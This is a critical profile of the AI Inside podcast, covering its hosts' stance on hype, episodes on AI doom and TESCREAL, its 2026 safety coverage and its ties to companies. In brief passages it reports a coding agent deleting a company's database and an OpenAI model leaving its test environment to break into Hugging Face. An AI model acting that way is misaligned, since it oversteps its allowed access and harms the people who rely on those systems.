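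Some episodes include an interview, and sometimes Howell tries out a product. In May 2026 he demonstrated Genie live, a Google model that generates virtual scenes a user can move through. In August, Howell and Jarvis set aside almost five minutes for him to show the Pebble Index 01, a ring that records short spoken notes. A 17-minute chapter from around the start of April was titled "Can we talk for a second about my time with Claude Cowork?", a reference to Anthropic's agent for office work. The speaker was almost certainly Howell, because Jarvis is usually named in the show's notes.

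### The promise about hype

By May 2024, Howell and Jarvis were using the show's description on Apple Podcasts to promise conversation "neither overhyping its potential nor dismissing public concerns about its development", and they still were in February 2026. By the end of May, their feed had a new description that promoted interviews with "the people actually building these systems" and listed guests from Google and Microsoft. The hosts may have just wanted a livelier advertisement, but the new description no longer gives listeners a standard to hold them to.

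Howell and Jarvis have often been sceptical of company claims. In November 2024, Howell and Jarvis (2024) called one chapter "Altman's latest AGI BS prediction". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. In April 2026 they compared two articles about the accuracy of the AI summaries in Google's search results. According to one headline, the summaries were correct nine times out of ten, and according to the other, they produced "millions of lies per hour". Both can be true, because Google answers so many searches that even a 10% error rate produces an enormous number of errors. The comparison showed listeners how a headline can make the same product look reliable or dangerous.

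The hosts were less careful on 4 August 2026, when Howell and Jarvis spent almost 22 minutes on mathematics. OpenAI's unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems for roughly $2,000 of computing. The episode notes exaggerated this impressive result by calling the problems "previously unsolvable", when they were only unsolved. But the hosts then discussed an objection from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of AI companies, who called the excitement a "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. He presumably meant that a system can excel at mathematics without being close to general intelligence.

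The hosts do not dismiss everyday public concerns about AI. In spring 2026 they covered cheating at Princeton, lawsuits written with chatbots, and a fiddler who sued Google because its AI summary had wrongly called him a sex offender. On 29 April, Howell and Jarvis spent over ten minutes discussing a coding agent that had deleted a company's database in nine seconds and an article by Marcus about such accidents. They have responded quite differently to the fear that AI could kill everyone.

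### Telling Howell's views from Jarvis's

Jarvis's opinions are much easier to find than Howell's. Between March and August 2026, the episode notes linked to or named at least five of Jarvis's essays or statements of principle, including "Technology does not belong to the technologists" and "Words Matter. Damnit." On 30 July he answered an OpenAI executive who had warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could become "AI communism". According to the notes, Jarvis agreed with Mark Zuckerberg "of all people". The same notes don't include Howell's opinion on the matter.

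The show notes mostly list what Howell and Jarvis discussed, and many chapter titles are just the headlines of other people's articles, so a chapter called "An AI kill switch solves for the wrong problem" doesn't mean Howell agrees. Someone who reads only the notes might still mistake Jarvis's positions for the show's.

Howell clearly wrote a few pieces himself. The notes for one July 2025 episode refer to "Jeff Jarvis and I", so he must have written them. In those notes, Howell and Jarvis raised the enormous spending on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the possibility of a financial bubble. Reletter lists an autumn 2024 newsletter titled "Agents and 'Open-ish' AI", a joke that suggests he doubted some companies' claims to be open.

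These fit the careful buyer's approach he took at TWiT, but none of them includes an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Attributing such a view to him would require a recording in which he gives it as his own opinion, not as a question to a guest.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt on the funding of AI doom

Critics use "AI doom" to label warnings that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has argued against these warnings twice on the show. In *Avocado in a Chair*, a members-only trial episode, Howell and Jarvis (2023) discussed her list of ten "frames" that journalists use for AI, from super-utopian to apocalyptic. She objected to coverage that considered only the dystopian frames and recommended looking at practical uses, such as healthcare. The conversation also covered quoting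 ethics researchers and other scholars instead of "the same old tech CEOs".

Weiss-Blatt's second appearance was more pointed. *Follow the Funding of AI Doom* (Howell and Jarvis, 2024), the third episode of the independent show, covered the organisations behind the warnings. Her argument begins with donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. These donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into work on AI risk. She argued that some of the groups they support use questionable surveys and carefully chosen messages to get frightening claims into the news, and that the resulting fear helps to justify regulation.

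The episode named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave grants, MIRI does research and advocacy, and the Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives money away. A journalist can fairly investigate whether money moving between such groups makes a small circle of people look like a broad consensus.

Weiss-Blatt also criticised the AI Impacts survey, which asks AI researchers what they expect from the technology. In the version published in January 2024, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and the wording clearly affected the answers. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform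 people at every task by 2047, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

AI Impacts replies that it limited what researchers could learn about the questions before they agreed to take part, so that the survey would not attract only worried researchers. This reduces the first problem but not the second. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers don't regard catastrophe as absurd, but poor evidence for any exact probability.

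People at MIRI answer the doubts about extinction more directly than the questions about money. In a discussion transcribed on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and cannot interpret the resulting numbers. He says that if they made something much smarter than humanity without being able to shape its goals, it would probably not care about people, and people would probably die. Marcus said in the same discussion that he thought extinction was not particularly likely.

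Nate Soares of MIRI made a related case to Jon Bateman on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. Soares wants the United States, China and other countries to work together to stop the development of superintelligence. Bateman noted in his introduction that the heads of the AI companies and respected independent experts also acknowledge the threat. This is relevant to the funding argument because many of these people do not depend on effective altruist donors. A critic could answer that executives benefit from making their products sound powerful, though the independent experts have less reason to exaggerate.

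Weiss-Blatt gave listeners a reason to check where a claim came from, but the funding behind an argument doesn't determine whether it is right, and this applies to both Yudkowsky and his critics. The published outline of the February 2024 episode ends with the need to take concerns seriously and explore AI responsibly, so the conversation may have been more balanced than its title suggests.

### Émile P. Torres and TESCREAL

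Five months later, in *The TESCREAL FAQ (with Émile P. Torres)*, Howell and Jarvis (2024) interviewed Torres, the philosopher who coined the term, about a different criticism. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are hopes for a future in which technology greatly extends human abilities and lifespans, machine intelligence advances rapidly, and civilisation spreads into space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to clearer thinking, in which Yudkowsky is a central figure. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who could live in the far future.

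Torres argues that these movements overlap in members, money and ideas, and that together they explain why companies are trying to build AGI. On this view, "doomers" and "accelerationists" are closer than they appear, because both imagine that AGI could create a wonderful future. They disagree about whether building it soon would kill everyone first. Mills, Warner and colleagues also explored the two camps' common origins in *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the documentary podcast The Last Invention.

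The interview also covered eugenics. In a paper that April, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had argued that the movements inherited the eugenicists' ambition to improve the human species. The historical connection is real, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But people can hold an idea today without wanting what its earlier proponents wanted. The acronym also groups people who disagree about a great deal, including effective altruists whose main concern is malaria. It is more useful for tracing influences in Silicon Valley than for describing what any one person there believes.

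Torres and Weiss-Blatt both dislike talk of AI doom, but they disagree more than that might suggest. Weiss-Blatt worries that fear will get in the way of useful technology, whereas Torres objects to the project of building AGI. Having both as guests gave listeners two reasons to distrust the same people.

Listeners did not hear the case for extinction risk from people who take it seriously. The guests Howell and Jarvis advertised in 2026 include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who dismisses fears of extinction, Ben Goertzel, a long-standing enthusiast for AGI, and product and research leaders from Google and Microsoft. Torres, who wrote a history of the idea of human extinction, comes closest to a specialist in the subject, but appeared as a critic. Nobody on the show's own list of notable guests is known mainly for thinking the risk is serious, though someone with that view may have appeared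 in another episode.

LeCun's ideas also came up repeatedly in the news discussions. Between March and May 2026, Howell and Jarvis covered his new company, a research paper and a video explaining his alternative to language models. In that approach, a system learns to predict how a scene will change without predicting every pixel. In early May they reported his advice to students to ignore AI doom narratives. An hour with Soares or Yudkowsky would have done more to keep the promise not to dismiss public concerns than another discussion of LeCun.

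### The safety stories of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Howell and Jarvis led with the news that an OpenAI model had left its test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They titled the episode "GPT-5.6 Broke Out and Hacked Hugging Face" and called the disclosure "wild". Going by the episode's approximate chapter times, they discussed it for about ten minutes, then spent more than twice as long on a popular Chinese model and the reaction to it in Washington.

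The following week, more than 1,100 AI workers, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the US government to help pace the development of AI. The hosts spent under two minutes on this request, over half of it on a response by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most new regulation of AI. They then spent four minutes on Sam Altman's statement that he was ready to slow down, and noted that he had contradicted himself in two interviews that week. They gave over ten minutes to a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI. According to the notes, a loophole would have exempted the incident that inspired the bill.

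On 19 August the lead story was OpenAI's decision to pause its biggest training run. The notes quoted Altman's admission that the company's models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended. The discussion lasted about eight minutes, compared with 13 for Google's purchase of data from Spirit Airlines.

Other commentators interpreted the Hugging Face incident in different ways. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called it by far the most severe of the known cases under discussion, and added that there could be others because AI companies had no duty to disclose such incidents. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued that stories about machines going rogue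 distracted from the real problem.

AI Inside's headline made the model the main character, which is the kind of headline Khlaaf objected to. It was also less measured than the coverage Weiss-Blatt had recommended on the same show. But the break-in happened, so reporting it wasn't scaremongering.

The show's tone changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the hosts asked who was paying people to warn about dangerous AI, and by 2026 they were opening the programme with an incident of that kind. A change in Howell's own tone is harder to establish, because the news changed a great deal in those two years and a presenter with the same opinions would have had to cover it differently. He hasn't announced a change of mind in any of the show's published notes, and in May 2026 the hosts were still giving LeCun's dismissal of doom a sympathetic, or at least regular, hearing. The dated episodes stop on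 19 August, so they don't show how he responded to that autumn's safety news.

### Music and creative work

Howell's interest in art is more personal. He describes himself as an independent musician, and the show's older description mentioned his "deep interest in AI's impacts on art and culture". He and Jarvis presented this interest as part of what he brought to the show, alongside Jarvis's knowledge of media.

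The subject comes up in many episodes. In April 2026, Howell and Jarvis spent nine minutes on a report from the streaming service Deezer that 44% of the songs uploaded there each day were AI-generated. They also discussed an AI recreation of the actor Val Kilmer for a film, Taylor Swift's attempt to trademark her voice, and a way to use Anthropic's Claude with the music program Ableton. That July they covered a hack that revealed the music generator Suno had collected recordings from YouTube and Deezer to train on.

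These stories cover both tools a musician might use and ways AI companies might use a musician's work without permission. Howell recommended Song Starter during the TWiT trial, which suggests that he was willing to try AI as a creative aid. The recommendation is little evidence of whether he thinks artists should be paid for training data, and the notes from 2026 do not record his view.

### Access to the companies

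Howell's demonstrations are a large part of the show's appeal, and its newer description promotes its access to AI companies. In early 2026, Howell and Jarvis interviewed Tulsee Doshi, who leads product development for Google's Gemini models. They asked her when to use Gemini's different modes, including Deep Think, which spends longer working through a problem. She described a surprising use for Deep Think in creative writing.

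Interviews like this can inform listeners because Doshi knows why Google designed its products as it did, which a reporter outside the company would have to guess. Howell also uses these tools himself, so he can ask about problems an ordinary customer would run into.

However, a host who wants the next interview has a reason to be gentle in this one, and Howell also needs Google's cooperation for his Android work. From the twelfth minute on, the chapters of the Doshi interview are about features, uses and the future of AI films, and none is about copyright or safety. This doesn't show that he avoided those subjects under pressure, since an interview with a product manager will naturally be about products. Still, a listener learned more about how to use Gemini than about the objections to it.

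Howell and Jarvis also spent a lot of time on Google in their news discussions. After its developer conference in May 2026, they discussed its announcements for about 40 minutes and wrote that it had made "its strongest case yet for winning the AI race". A week later they spent four minutes on an article about Google's AI search being "so broken" that it could misread an ordinary query as an instruction. They also covered the late arrival of a new Gemini model and a German ruling that made Google liable for false answers in its AI summaries. Access to Google didn't keep them from covering bad news about the company, though it may have affected how much time they gave the good news.

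Sponsorship raises a similar problem, and Howell is fairly open about it. The notes for sponsored episodes begin with the sponsor's name, including those for an Airia-sponsored episode in which Howell and Jarvis interviewed a Microsoft researcher. The hosts have also criticised a much closer arrangement, OpenAI's purchase of a technology podcast. They discussed it for nearly 13 minutes in April 2026, about two weeks after Airia's sponsorship ended, citing one article that called it "buying influence" and another that called it "sleazy".

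An advertiser has less power over a show than an owner because the host can replace the advertiser. Free products and early access are harder for listeners to judge because they come without a sponsor's message. Readers can't tell from the notes for Howell's Pebble ring demonstration whether he bought the ring or the company lent it to him. If he explained that on air, repeating it in the notes would take one line.
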